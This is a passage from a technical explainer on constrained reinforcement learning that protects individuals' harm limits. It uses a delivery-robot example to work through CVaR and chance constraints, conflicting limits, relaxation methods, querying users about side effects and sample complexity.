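The union bound is exact here because the robot never harms both people on the same day. When harms coincide, it is too strict. Suppose a new route D earns 10 and costs Ana and Ben 4 each, and the robot can choose only between D and C. A joint cap of 10% allows D on 10% of days, with a reward of 2.8. The union bound counts each of those days twice, so it allows only 5%, with a reward of 2.4, however the designer splits the cap. An exact alternative in *Event Constrained Programming* is to constrain the largest excess:

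Pr( max_i ( L_i − b_i ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

### Losses that build up over an episode

These limits are easy to handle when an episode is a single decision. A chance constraint is then an average limit on a cost that equals 1 in harmful episodes and 0 in others. The limits are harder to handle when a person's loss builds up over several steps, because the occupancy measure no longer contains enough information to determine the chance or severity of a large total loss.

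Drawing a route every morning gives the same occupancy measure as drawing one route at the start and keeping it. But the probability that Ana's total loss over 100 days exceeds 150 is about 0.3% with daily draws and 25% with a single draw. The occupancy measures are equal, so no constraint on the occupancy measure alone can accept the first policy and reject the second.

Memoryless policies are also no longer enough. Suppose an episode lasts two days, only routes A and C are available, and each trip along route A has a 50% chance of causing Ana a loss of 4 and otherwise causes her none. Her total loss must never exceed 4. A robot that knows the day but not what has happened to Ana can risk route A only once, so it earns 10 + 2 = 12. A robot that also knows her loss so far can take route A on the first day, and again on the second if the first trip did no harm. It earns 10 + (10 + 2)/2 = 16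 on average.

The remedy is to include each person's running loss in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that Xu and Mannor (2011) tracked accumulated reward this way for chance-constrained problems. Chow and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with showing that an optimal policy under a CVaR limit needs only the current state, the time and the accumulated cost.

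Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use the amount of loss that each person can still suffer before exceeding their limit. Write m for the list of these remaining allowances and q_i(s,m,h) for the probability that person i's allowance runs out by the end, starting from state s at step h. For a policy that takes action a in that situation,

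q_i(s,m,h) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) q_i(s′,m′,h+1),

where m′ is what remains of the allowances after this step's losses. At the end, q_i is 1 if person i's allowance has run out and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there gives the violation probability at the start. In the two-day example, always taking route A gives Ana a violation probability of 1/4, and stopping after the first harm gives 0.

To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi cut off the distant future and round the amounts, always in the cautious direction. They acknowledge that this can reject a policy that meets the true limit if its losses often end up just below it. The policy that stops after one harm would fail their test however fine the rounding, because Ana's total is sometimes exactly 4. A limit slightly above 4 would solve the problem.

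The table has to cover every combination of people's allowances. Ben's remaining allowance affects which routes the robot can use, and therefore what happens to Ana, so the robot can't plan for them separately. In the two-day example, each person's allowance is 4, 0 or exhausted, so K people have 3^K combinations. For 20 people, the table needs about 3.5 billion entries for each ordinary state at each step. With 100 levels per person, ten people have 10^20 combinations. A neural network needs only one extra input per person, but it still has to learn what to do across all these combinations.

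If losses are never negative, setting t = 0 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that CVaR_α(L_i) is at most E[L_i]/α, so an average limit of αb_i guarantees a CVaR of at most b_i. The designer can then use the linear program without tracking running losses. For the daily robot, an average limit of 0.1 gives the same solution as the CVaR limit. In the weekly example, however, a CVaR limit of 4 becomes an average limit of 0.4, so the robot can take route A only once in ten weeks, and the weekly reward falls from 22 to 14.8.

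### Plans that change partway through

A plan that meets a CVaR limit at the start of an episode may break the same limit when the agent reconsiders it later. Suppose roadworks slow every route except A on 2.5% of mornings, and the robot plans to take route A on those mornings and route C on all others. Before the robot knows whether there are roadworks that day, Ana's 10% CVaR is 4 × 0.025/0.1 = 1, which meets her limit. Once it sees the roadworks, her CVaR under the same plan is 4. If the robot solved the problem again with the same limit, it would take route A with a probability of only 2.5%. It would abandon its own plan although nothing unforeseen had happened, which is called time inconsistency.

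Reapplying average limits partway through causes a similar problem, but the agent can stay consistent by keeping the original Lagrange multipliers. For CVaR, it must also keep each person's original t_i and running loss. With λ_i and t_i fixed, the penalty (λ_i/α) max(0, L_i − t_i) depends only on the final loss, which the agent can calculate from the running loss and what happens next. Researchers call this running total the "stock", and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the agent uses it to determine how its current choice affects the distribution of outcomes as seen from the beginning.

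Consistency in this sense doesn't help Ana on a morning with roadworks. She can see that the robot is going to harm her, but the guarantee is an average that includes mornings when it wouldn't. A designer who thinks the limit should protect her then too can use a dynamic risk measure, which at each stage applies a risk measure to the risk that remains at the next stage.

But such measures can be very strict. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of meeting a blocked road and, if it does, a 10% chance of slipping on the detour and causing Ana a loss of 4. She loses 4 on 1% of days and nothing on the others, so her ordinary 10% CVaR is 0.4. Applied in stages, the measure first assigns the detour a CVaR of 4, because slipping is the worst tenth of outcomes there. Days with a detour are in turn the worst tenth of days, so it assigns the whole day a CVaR of 4, the same as if Ana were certain to lose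 4.

*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduced the computation needed to use these measures. Its method learns from complete episodes, whereas earlier methods ran simulations inside simulations to estimate the risk at each stage. However, the agent's objective is to minimise a dynamic risk, and the method does not set a separate limit for each person.

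### Policy gradients for CVaR limits

The coin-toss argument behind the linear program and strong duality also fails for CVaR. Suppose Ana loses 1 every day under one policy, and under another she loses 4 on 2.5% of days and nothing on the rest. Both policies have a 10% CVaR of 1. If the robot tosses a coin between them, Ana loses 4 on 1.25% of days and 1 on half of all days. Her average loss in the worst tenth is then (1.25% × 4 + 8.75% × 1)/10% = 1.375, which violates a limit of 1 even though each policy meets it.

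The argument holds again if each t_i is fixed, because t_i + E[max(0, L_i − t_i)]/α is then an ordinary average of a modified loss. If two policies each keep this average below the limit, any mixture of them does too. The algorithm then has to find the right t_i for every protected person as well as the policy.

Chow and colleagues search for t, the policy and the multiplier together, with a single CVaR limit. In the present notation, each round of their policy-gradient algorithm does the following:

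1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record the total loss in each.
2. Raise t if more than a fraction α of the episodes have losses of at least t, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Adjust the policy towards more reward, but with a penalty of (λ/α)(L − t) for every episode whose loss L exceeds t.
4. Raise the multiplier λ if the estimated CVaR is above the limit, and lower it if it is below.

The step sizes make t change fastest and λ slowest, so the slower quantities are nearly constant while each faster one adjusts. For a chance constraint, the algorithm doesn't need t, and it applies a fixed penalty of λ to every episode over the limit.

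Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges, but only to a local optimum. They also developed versions that learn during an episode, with a value function to reduce the noise in the updates. For these, the state includes a running allowance that starts at t and changes at each step to

(allowance − cost)/γ.

Dividing the remaining budget by γ restates it in the next step's terms. The agent is penalized for exceeding the budget only when the episode ends, so it gets little information from the steps in between. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that researchers have often resorted to capping rewards or adjusting the level of risk aversion during training. As its title suggests, it instead spreads the learning signal across the episode.

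Applying the limit to each step's cost, rather than to the total for the episode, avoids running losses entirely. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, do this with any number of constraints. In terms of losses, they replace each cost c_i by

t_i + max(0, c_i − t_i)/α,

which depends only on the current state and action. For fixed t, the problem is an ordinary CMDP, and existing training methods can solve it. Lee and colleagues prove that their Lagrangian method loses nothing if some policy gives every constraint positive slack throughout a range of t values around the best ones. They point out that Chow and colleagues established no such relation between their relaxed problem and the original.

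In tests on standard benchmarks, the method reduced violations of the risk limits. However, it limits harm in single steps, not harm that accumulates. If the robot did Ana 0.5 units of harm every day for 100 days, it would meet a per-step CVaR limit of 1 even though her total harm was 50. Per-step CVaR also depends only on the occupancy measure, so it doesn't distinguish between a new random draw each day to decide whether Ana is harmed and a single draw that can leave her harmed every day.

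### Distributional critics and spectral risk

An ordinary cost critic estimates only the average future cost to one person, whereas a distributional critic estimates the whole distribution, for instance as a list of equally likely values. An algorithm can then read the tail directly from the distribution, but it still has to combine the tails from different states correctly.

Some methods underestimate the risk by calculating the CVaR from each state the agent visits and averaging the results. In the roadworks example, Ana's CVaR is 4 on the 2.5% of mornings with roadworks and 0 on the others, so the average is 0.1, while her actual CVaR is 1.

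Other methods assume that losses follow a normal distribution and calculate CVaR from the mean and standard deviation. If Ana loses 4 on 2.5% of days, this gives a 10% CVaR of about 1.2 instead of 1, which is slightly too cautious. But it gives a 1% CVaR of about 1.8 instead of 4, the amount she loses on all of her worst 1% of days.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) use a broader family, spectral risk measures, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*. Each is a weighted average of all possible losses in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. CVaR is the one that gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to the rest. Another is half the average loss plus half the 10% CVaR. For Ana this equals 22a when a is at most 10%, so a limit of 1 would allow route A on about 4.5% of days.

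The algorithm separates the two searches. An inner search finds the best policy for given values of t (or for a longer list of such numbers if the weights have more than one step), and an outer search looks for the best values. Trying every combination would take time exponential in the number of constraints, so Kim and colleagues maintain a probability distribution over the values and gradually shift it towards those whose policies earn high rewards without violating the limits. They proved that this finds the global optimum when the numbers of augmented states, actions and candidate values are finite. They say earlier methods for such problems guaranteed only a local optimum.

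The algorithm was tested on simulated robots under CVaR limits with a 25% tail. In the walking tasks, two- and four-legged robots had to follow a target speed within limits on balance, body height and the timing of their steps. In the other tasks, robots had to reach targets or press buttons without hitting obstacles. Among the methods that stayed within the limits, the algorithm got the most reward in every task. A method that averaged the CVaR over states got more reward in the obstacle tasks but exceeded the limits, as expected, because this averaging underestimates the risk.

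However, these experiments don't test the full theory. To compare the methods on equal terms, Kim and colleagues removed the running costs from the inputs of their policy and critic networks, although the convergence proof relies on those inputs. The experiments also used at most three constraints, none of which represented a person.

Lu and Yi's algorithm gives a guarantee for separate chance constraints when the transition probabilities are unknown. It estimates these probabilities from samples, then computes each violation probability using the worst values that are plausible given the samples. Because the same estimates apply to every policy, the designer doesn't need new data to check each one. The guarantee assumes that a planner can find the best policy that passes the check, which may be very hard. For policies that randomise, Lu and Yi use a policy-gradient method with weaker guarantees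 of optimality, and check each policy on separate data before accepting it.

### Rare losses need many samples

If the robot follows the CVaR solution, it takes route A on 2.5% of days. The designer then needs about 3,900 days of data to estimate Ana's 10% CVaR of 1 with a standard error of 0.1. Estimating her average loss of 1 under the original solution with the same accuracy takes about 300 days. With a 1% tail, the CVaR limit allows route A on only 0.25% of days, and the estimate takes about 40,000 days. Both CVaR estimates require data that include about 100 days on which Ana loses 4. This is tolerable in a simulator, but on a real street the designer would have to harm Ana about 100 times to check whether the limit was met.

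Small batches also cause problems during training. With a 1% tail and 100 episodes per update, the estimated CVaR is the single worst loss in the batch. In 78% of batches, Ana isn't harmed, so the estimate is zero and her multiplier falls. In the rest, the estimate is 4 and her multiplier jumps. The estimates average about 0.89, below the true value of 1, so the algorithm tends to allow slightly too much harm.

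Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes in a test where a buyer had to decide when to accept a fluctuating price. With a 5% tail, about 25,000 of those episodes directly affect the CVaR.

*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks chance constraints by sorting the results of simulated runs. For example, with 100 runs and a 10% cap on the chance of exceeding the loss limit, the 90th-smallest loss must be within the limit. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is subject to sampling error. A policy that exceeds the limit 12% of the time would pass about a third of the time.

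Learning the transition probabilities can reduce the data needed when a rare loss requires several more common events. In the example with the blocked road and the slip, estimating the 1% chance of harm to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 whole episodes. If the designer can sample the two events separately, about 1,800 samples of each are enough. Lu and Yi's guarantee assumes this kind of access, with the learner able to sample any state and action it chooses. A simulator can provide that, but the estimates are then only as accurate as its model of how often robots slip.

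## When the limits cannot all be met

Most of the methods so far assume that some policy meets every limit. Kushwaha and colleagues state this assumption when they define the CMDP. But suppose the city closes route C. The robot must now take route A or B every day, so Ana's and Ben's expected losses always add up to 4. Their limits add up to only 2, so at least one of them must have an expected loss above their limit.

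### Three situations that look alike in training

During training, the designer may see only that someone's loss stays above their limit and the multipliers keep rising. This can happen because the limits conflict, as they do when route C is closed, but it can also happen when all the limits can be met.

A feasible policy may exist that the network can't represent. Suppose that exactly one of Ana and Ben is at home each day, with equal probability, and that a route harms only someone who is at home. A robot that can see who is at home can take the other route and harm nobody. A network without this input causes a total expected loss of 2 a day whatever it does, so it can't meet limits of 0.5 each. The designer should add the missing input rather than raise the limits. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes the same problem in forecasting, where there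 may be no parameter settings that keep all of a model's errors under the chosen limits.

Another possibility is that a feasible policy exists but training hasn't reached it. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the constraint is a minimum level of success at a task. An untrained agent can't reach that level, so the multiplier grows at first even though the constraint can be met. Some algorithms, such as the one in *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026), include a recovery step for policies that violate a limit.

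Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro point out in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) that dual methods can guarantee a feasible result only by randomising over all their solutions. More training may therefore not show whether the limits can all be met.

Small measurement errors can also make compatible limits appear to conflict. If both limits were 2 and route C were closed, the robot could meet them only by splitting its days equally between A and B. If it then estimated Ana's loss from route A as 4.01 instead of 4, it would find no feasible policy. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) warn in *Resilient Constrained Learning* that even extremely accurate estimates can cause this kind of problem.

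### Multipliers that never settle

With route C closed, each update in dual descent changes the sum of the two multipliers by

η (J_A − 1) + η (J_B − 1) = η (4 − 2) = 2η,

whichever route the robot takes. Resetting a negative multiplier to zero can only add to this, so the sum rises by at least twice the step size at every update.

With a step size of 0.5 and both multipliers starting at zero, the robot alternates between A and B. After 100 rounds, the multipliers are 50 for Ana and 50.5 for Ben. Route A then scores −190 and route B −194, and the rewards of 10 and 8 hardly affect the scores. Penalties this large can destabilise learning. To prevent this, *Value constrained model-free continuous control* rescales the reward and the cost together so that the combined score stays bounded, but rescaling can't make conflicting limits compatible.

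A multiplier that keeps growing is a better warning sign than a large one. When route C was open, neither multiplier went above 3. But a designer who looks only at the first few rounds can't tell whether the limits can all be met, because the multipliers rise at first either way.

Multipliers can settle even when the robot has no feasible policy. Suppose route C is closed, both limits are 2, and the robot can use only deterministic policies. Each such policy causes someone a harm of 4, so none is feasible. But dual descent alternates between A and B, so the average harm meets both limits, and the multipliers never exceed 1.

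### A certificate of infeasibility

To prove that the limits conflict, the designer can choose a non-negative weight w_i for each protected person, ignore the reward, and find the policy with the lowest weighted loss. This is an ordinary MDP. If

min_π Σ_i w_i J_i(π) > Σ_i w_i b_i,

then no policy is feasible. A feasible policy would have J_i ≤ b_i for every person, so its weighted loss could not exceed the weighted limits.

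With route C closed and a weight of 1 on each person, the lowest weighted loss is 4 and the weighted limits add up to 2. The designer can also use the multipliers as weights. After only two rounds of dual descent, they are 1 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben, which gives route A a weighted loss of 4 and route B one of 6. Both losses exceed the weighted limits, which add up to 2.5, so the designer already has a proof that the limits cannot all be met.

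If the weights add up to 1, they work only when Ana's is between 1/4 and 3/4. Outside that range, the robot can keep the weighted loss within the weighted limits by always harming whoever has the lower weight.

If the limits of a finite CMDP conflict, some set of weights proves it. The combinations of losses that policies can produce form a convex set, because mixing two policies averages their losses. The combinations that meet every limit form another convex set. When the limits conflict, the two sets don't overlap, so a flat boundary separates them, and its slope gives the weights. None of the weights is negative, because lowering someone's loss never violates a limit.

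A linear program can find the best weights directly. It chooses a policy and a number t to

minimise t subject to J_i(π) ≤ b_i + t for every person i.

The result, t, is the smallest possible value of the largest excess. For the robot, t is 1 and each person's multiplier is 1/2. With these multipliers as weights, the lowest weighted loss is 2, which exceeds the weighted limit of 1 by exactly t. If route C were open, t would be −1, and the Slater constant would be −t, or 1.

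The weights also help locate the conflict, since the proof doesn't depend on the limits of anyone whose weight is zero. In a district of 1,000 people, the designer may find that only five have conflicting limits.

However, the proof requires the true minimum weighted loss. If a neural network learns a policy with a weighted loss of 4, a better policy may still exist. The certificate also covers mixtures of policies, so it can't show that the deterministic robot is unable to meet limits of 2. For any weights, one of the two routes keeps that robot's weighted loss within the weighted limits.

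### Ways to relax the limits

When the limits conflict, at least one person's loss must exceed their limit. With route C closed, the robot can move one unit of loss from Ben to Ana by replacing a quarter of a day on route B with a quarter of a day on route A, which adds 0.5 to the reward. The reward is therefore 8 + J_A/2, where J_A is Ana's loss, and each method of relaxing the limits gives a different J_A.

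| Method | Share of A, B | Loss to Ana | Loss to Ben | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total excess | 75%, 25% | 3 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Smallest largest excess | 50%, 50% | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Reward minus half the sum of squared excesses | 56%, 44% | 2.25 | 1.75 | 9.125 |
| Ana's limit first | 25%, 75% | 1 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Ben's limit first | 75%, 25% | 3 | 1 | 9.5 |

Minimising the total excess doesn't determine how to divide it. The total is 2 whenever both losses are between 1 and 3, so the robot picks the division that earns the most, and Ana bears the whole excess. Weighting the excesses differently still leaves one person bearing all of it. If Ana's excess counts for 1.01 and Ben's for 1, the robot keeps Ana at her limit and makes Ben lose 3.

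Minimising the largest excess divides the burden equally here, and the answer doesn't depend on the rewards. But it can leave other people unprotected when one person's excess is unavoidable. Suppose Cara lives beside the depot, loses 4 a day whichever route the robot takes, and also has a limit of 1. The largest excess is then at least 3, so the robot can take route A every day and make Ana lose 4 without increasing the largest excess. The designer can prevent this by minimising the largest excess first, then the second largest, and so on. Ana and Ben then lose 2 each again.

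The designer must also decide how to compare excesses when the limits differ. Suppose Ana's limit were 0.5 and Ben's 1.5. Exceeding both limits by the same amount would give them losses of 1.5 and 2.5. Exceeding both by the same proportion would give each a loss of twice their limit, or 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben.

The squared penalty comes between the other two methods. The robot maximises

8 + J_A/2 − ½(J_A − 1)² − ½(J_B − 1)², with J_B = 4 − J_A.

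Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/2 − (J_A − 1) + (3 − J_A) = 0, so J_A = 2.25. Because the penalty grows faster than the excess, the robot doesn't put the whole burden on Ana, but the higher reward on route A still makes her share larger than Ben's.

### Resilient constrained learning

This squared penalty is an example of resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues developed for supervised learning. The name comes from ecology, where resilient systems adapt to disruption by changing how they operate. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to CMDPs. The agent chooses the policy and the relaxations u_i together, to

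maximise J_r(π) − h(u) subject to J_i(π) ≤ b_i + u_i for every person i,

where h(u) is the cost of relaxing the limits. At the solution, the marginal cost of relaxing each limit equals the reward that a little more relaxation would bring, which is the limit's multiplier.

If h(u) is half the sum of squares, the marginal cost of each relaxation is u_i. The robot's relaxations are 1.25 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben, so the multipliers on their limits are also 1.25 and 0.75. The two routes then tie, since 10 − 4 × 1.25 and 8 − 4 × 0.75 both equal 5. The squared term that Müller and colleagues add to the Lagrangian has the same effect as a relaxation cost of u_i²/(2τ), so designers who use it to stop oscillations are also relaxing the limits.

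Relaxation stops the multipliers from growing forever. Ding and colleagues assume only that some policy has positive slack after relaxation, which the agent can ensure by relaxing the limits far enough. For example, an equal split between A and B with relaxations of 2 leaves each person a slack of 1. It earns 9 and has a relaxation cost of 4, for a score of 5. The best score is 8.0625, so the multipliers can add up to at most (8.0625 − 5)/1, or about 3.1, and their actual sum is 2.

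The basic algorithm adds one step to each round of the primal-dual method. It increases u_i if the multiplier λ_i is above the marginal cost of relaxing person i's limit, and reduces u_i if λ_i is below it. It then updates the multipliers using the relaxed limits b_i + u_i instead of the original limits b_i.

Ding and colleagues prove that the average error falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. This guarantee covers only the average, so individual policies can still swing between favoring Ana and favoring Ben. They also give an algorithm whose last policy converges, though the proof requires, among other things, that the agent can start in any state.

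One of their experiments used a larger version of the monitoring problem from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, with minimum times for two areas deliberately set so that the robot couldn't meet them. Without relaxation, the learned policy neglected the third area, the only one that earned reward. With relaxation, it divided its time among all three. In a smaller version of the task, the algorithms relaxed one minimum more than the other, according to how hard each was to meet.

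A limit is "difficult" here if meeting it means giving up a lot of reward, which is a doubtful reason for letting Ana suffer more than Ben. If route A's reward rises from 10 to 12, Ana's loss under the squared penalty rises from 2.25 to 2.5. At a reward of 20, the robot takes route A every day, and Ana loses 4. Minimising the largest excess would keep her loss at 2 in both cases.

The method can also relax limits that the agent could have met. Suppose route C reopens. At the original limits, the multipliers are 2 and 1.5 but the marginal cost of relaxing either limit is zero, so the robot relaxes both. It keeps relaxing them until it no longer uses route C, and Ana again loses 2.25. Hounie and colleagues intend this, because they think limits that are feasible but hard to meet should also be relaxed. That may be reasonable for an image classifier's accuracy targets, but it defeats the purpose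 of a limit on harm.

A different relaxation cost can avoid the problem. With 3u_i + ½u_i² for each person, the marginal cost starts at 3, above both multipliers, so the robot keeps both limits at 1 if route C is open. If route C is closed, the relaxations have to add up to 2. The linear part then adds 6 however the robot divides them, and the squared part gives losses of 2.25 and 1.75 as before.

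The linear part alone would also protect the original limits while route C was open, but Ana would lose 3 once the route closed. Hounie and colleagues show that a linear relaxation cost is equivalent to fixed penalties as long as nobody has slack. To use either version, the designer needs to know roughly how large the multipliers can get. It may be simpler to compute t first and relax the limits only if t is positive.

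### Priority orders

The designer can rank the limits instead of penalising each relaxation. In a small problem, the designer then solves a series of linear programs. The first minimises the excess over the most important limit. The second holds that excess at its minimum and minimises the excess over the next limit, and so on. The last program maximises the reward without increasing any of the excesses.

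If Ana's limit comes first, she loses 1, Ben loses 3 and the robot earns 8.5. If Ben's comes first, he loses 1, Ana loses 3 and the robot earns 9.5. This gives the operator a financial reason to favour Ben, so the operator shouldn't be the only one who chooses the order. Tossing a coin each morning to decide whose limit comes first would give each of them an expected loss of 2.

Ranking kinds of harm is easier to defend than ranking people. Suppose Ana and Ben each have one limit for injury and another for noise. The robot could first minimise the largest excess over the injury limits, then do the same for noise. An injury to either person would then take priority over noise for both, and neither person would take priority over the other.

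A strict order ignores how much a small improvement for those at the top harms those further down. If Ana's limit came first and the designer lowered it from 1 to 0.9, the robot would move another 0.1 of loss to Ben, even if he were already close to serious harm. The designer can soften this by allowing a small tolerance at each stage. With a tolerance of 0.5 on Ana's limit, the robot could give Ana a loss of 1.5 and Ben a loss of 2.5, but it would be sure to use the tolerance for Ben's benefit only if it put reducing his excess loss before increasing the reward.

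### When the default is itself harmful

If the robot can also stay at the depot, earning nothing and harming nobody, it can do that instead of taking route C, and the limits no longer conflict. It then takes routes A and B on a quarter of the days each, stays at the depot on the rest, and earns an average of 4.5 a day.

But suppose Ben depends on the deliveries and loses 3 on any day without one. If the robot never leaves the depot, he loses three times his limit, so the limits conflict again. It would be fairer than never leaving for the robot to take route A on three days out of seven and stay put on the rest, which gives Ana and Ben expected losses of 12/7 each, or about 1.7.

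Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, stress that a default course of action represents what would happen anyway and is not necessarily safe. A default chosen as a reference for measuring harm may therefore be a poor one to follow in an emergency.

Stopping partway through a task can also cause harm that would not have happened if the agent had never started. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it then does nothing, the wind knocks over a vase, so it has to close the door to prevent this. A fallback must therefore be safe to start from whatever state the agent is in when it needs one.

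It may also be unclear what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues mention a proposal to define it as switching the agent off, but note that this is hard to express as a policy when the environment has no such action. Switching off a delivery robot may also cause harm if it is in the middle of a road. The designer could give the robot a separate policy for pulling over, but would then need to check the losses that this policy causes each person.

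### Asking people which limits can give way

People may be willing to accept more harm than their limits allow, but the agent shouldn't assume so. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that doesn't know which features of its surroundings it may change. The robot leaves every unknown feature unchanged until the user permits the change, which amounts to a limit of zero on changes to each one.

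Most questions about what the user permits aren't worth asking, because the answers wouldn't change the optimal plan. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The robot never asks about a third box or another door, because no optimal route would disturb them whatever the user permitted. Finding the relevant features can require solving a planning problem for every combination of them, which limits the method to problems where few features matter.

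This first method assumes that the robot already has a safe policy and can ask one question, covering several features, to find a better policy. For each possible question, the robot calculates the most reward it could miss by not asking a different one. It then asks the question for which this amount is smallest. In gridworld tests with ten carpets, the method produced questions as good as those from an exhaustive search but took much less time.

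*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, considers a robot that starts without a known safe policy. Staying still would disturb nothing, but the robot must also achieve its goal. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user.

Suppose the robot has two paths. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The robot succeeds if the user permits every change on at least one path. The user permits a change to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and to each of the others with probability 0.6.

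If the robot asks about feature 1 first, a refusal rules out both paths and ends the search. If the user agrees, the robot asks about feature 2, and about feature 3 only if the user refuses feature 2. The expected number of questions is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be permitted on the most promising path asks 2.24 questions on average.

Zhang and colleagues use irreducible infeasible sets to choose good questions. Each set contains forbidden changes that together make every path unsafe, but permitting any one of them would make some path safe. Here the sets are {1} and {2, 3}. The robot has found a safe policy once the user has permitted at least one change in each set. It has proved that no safe policy exists once the user has forbidden at least one change on each path.

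One of their rules scores a question by its expected progress towards both outcomes. Feature 1 belongs to one of the two sets and lies on both paths, so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each. The first question under this rule is therefore about feature 1, which is the optimal choice.

The best first question depends on the probabilities. If the user permits feature 1 with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1, there is probably no safe policy, and asking about features 2 and 3 is the quickest way to prove it. The same rule still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which estimates how many questions remain, starts with feature 2 and needs 2.09. Both rules came close to the optimum in tests with up to 14 carpets, where finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question.

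The formula Zhang and colleagues use to list the infeasible sets can miss some, because it requires each set to share exactly one feature with every path. If one path changes features 1 and 2, another changes 2 and 3, and a third changes 1 and 3, no set meets this requirement, although forbidding any two features blocks all three paths. A robot that took the empty list to mean it had found a safe policy would stop asking too soon. It can avoid this by checking the linear program before it stops, as Zhang and colleagues do in their larger tests.

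With route C closed, Ana's and Ben's limits need to rise by 2 in total. The robot could ask one of them to accept an expected loss of 3, and ask the other only if the first refuses. If each would agree with probability 0.5, it succeeds 75% of the time and asks 1.5 questions on average. Or it could ask both to accept an expected loss of 2, stopping if the first refuses. If each would agree to that with probability 0.8, it succeeds 64% of the time and asks 1.8 questions on average, but neither person has to bear the whole increase.

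These figures assume that people answer honestly and independently. If the robot needs only one volunteer, Ana has a reason to refuse and hope that Ben accepts. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because a single user answers every question, and they leave robots with several users for future work. With per-person limits, the operator can't give permission on Ana's behalf without removing the protection her limit was meant to provide. If she and Ben both refuse, the robot has to stop, and the designer still needs a way for it to stop safely.

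## How data and computation grow with the number of limits

So far, the designer has mostly known the transition probabilities and everyone's losses. In practice, the robot often has to estimate them, and the estimates must be good enough to protect everyone at once. Adding people requires little extra data if every observation includes everyone's losses. It can require much more if the best policy has to use more actions, or if the new limits leave less slack.

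### Estimating many losses from the same data

Suppose the designer watches a fixed policy for N independent days and records each person's loss, which is between 0 and 1 a day. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate for one person is wrong by more than e with probability at most

2 exp(−2Ne²).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of K estimates is wrong by more than e is at most 2K exp(−2Ne²). Setting this equal to an accepted failure probability δ and solving for N gives

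N = ln(2K/δ) / (2e²).

With e = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the designer needs 738 days of data for one person, 1,659 for 100 people and 3,501 for a million. Different people's losses don't have to be independent, since the union bound holds even if Ana and Ben always suffer losses together.

Vaswani and colleagues note that the same argument applies when a learner has to estimate the reward and K cost functions as well as the transitions. The data requirement then grows by a factor of order log(K+1), where the extra 1 is for the reward. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, write out the confidence bound for an agent that learns over T episodes. After N(s,a) visits to a state-action pair, the error in each estimated cost is at most

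√( 4 ln(T|S||A|K/δ) / N(s,a) )

for all pairs, people and episodes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 episodes, 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 5%, protecting 1,000 people instead of one requires 36% more visits for the same accuracy.

The increase is this small only if each visit reveals everyone's cost. If the designer can survey only one person a day, 100 people require about 166,000 days of data instead of 1,659. The designer can reduce this number by working out in advance which people a route cannot affect.

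The logarithm also covers only estimating the costs. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues rounds its single Lagrange multiplier to a grid, and their proof requires accurate estimates at every grid point. With K multipliers and G values for each, the grid has G^K points, so the union bound contributes K ln G instead of ln G. A direct extension of the proof would therefore multiply the data requirement by up to about K. The designer could instead take the union bound over all |A|^|S| deterministic policies, which multiplies the requirement by about |S| ln|A| regardless of the number of people. Both factors come from the method of proof, and a better proof might remove them.

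In large problems, K can also matter through the features that describe each state and action. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes that the reward, the cost and the transition probabilities are all linear in d known features. If the agent may exceed its limit by ε, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, regardless of the number of states.

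The analysis covers a single limit. With K limits, the features would have to express every person's cost function. Since d features can express at most d linearly independent functions, d must be at least K if the K cost functions are linearly independent, and the bound then grows at least as fast as K². If a person's loss depends only on how often the robot uses their street, the features only need to distinguish streets, so more residents on the same street do not increase d.

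### Policies that depend on more actions

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, study an agent that learns only from existing records. They found a case in which the number of limits matters much more than a logarithm. Their lower bound on the number of records is of order

min( |S||A|, |S|+K ) × C* / ( (1−γ)³ε² ),

where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward and C* measures how well the records cover the best policy. If the best policy takes route B on 25% of days but the records come from a driver who took it on 1% of days, C* is at least 25.

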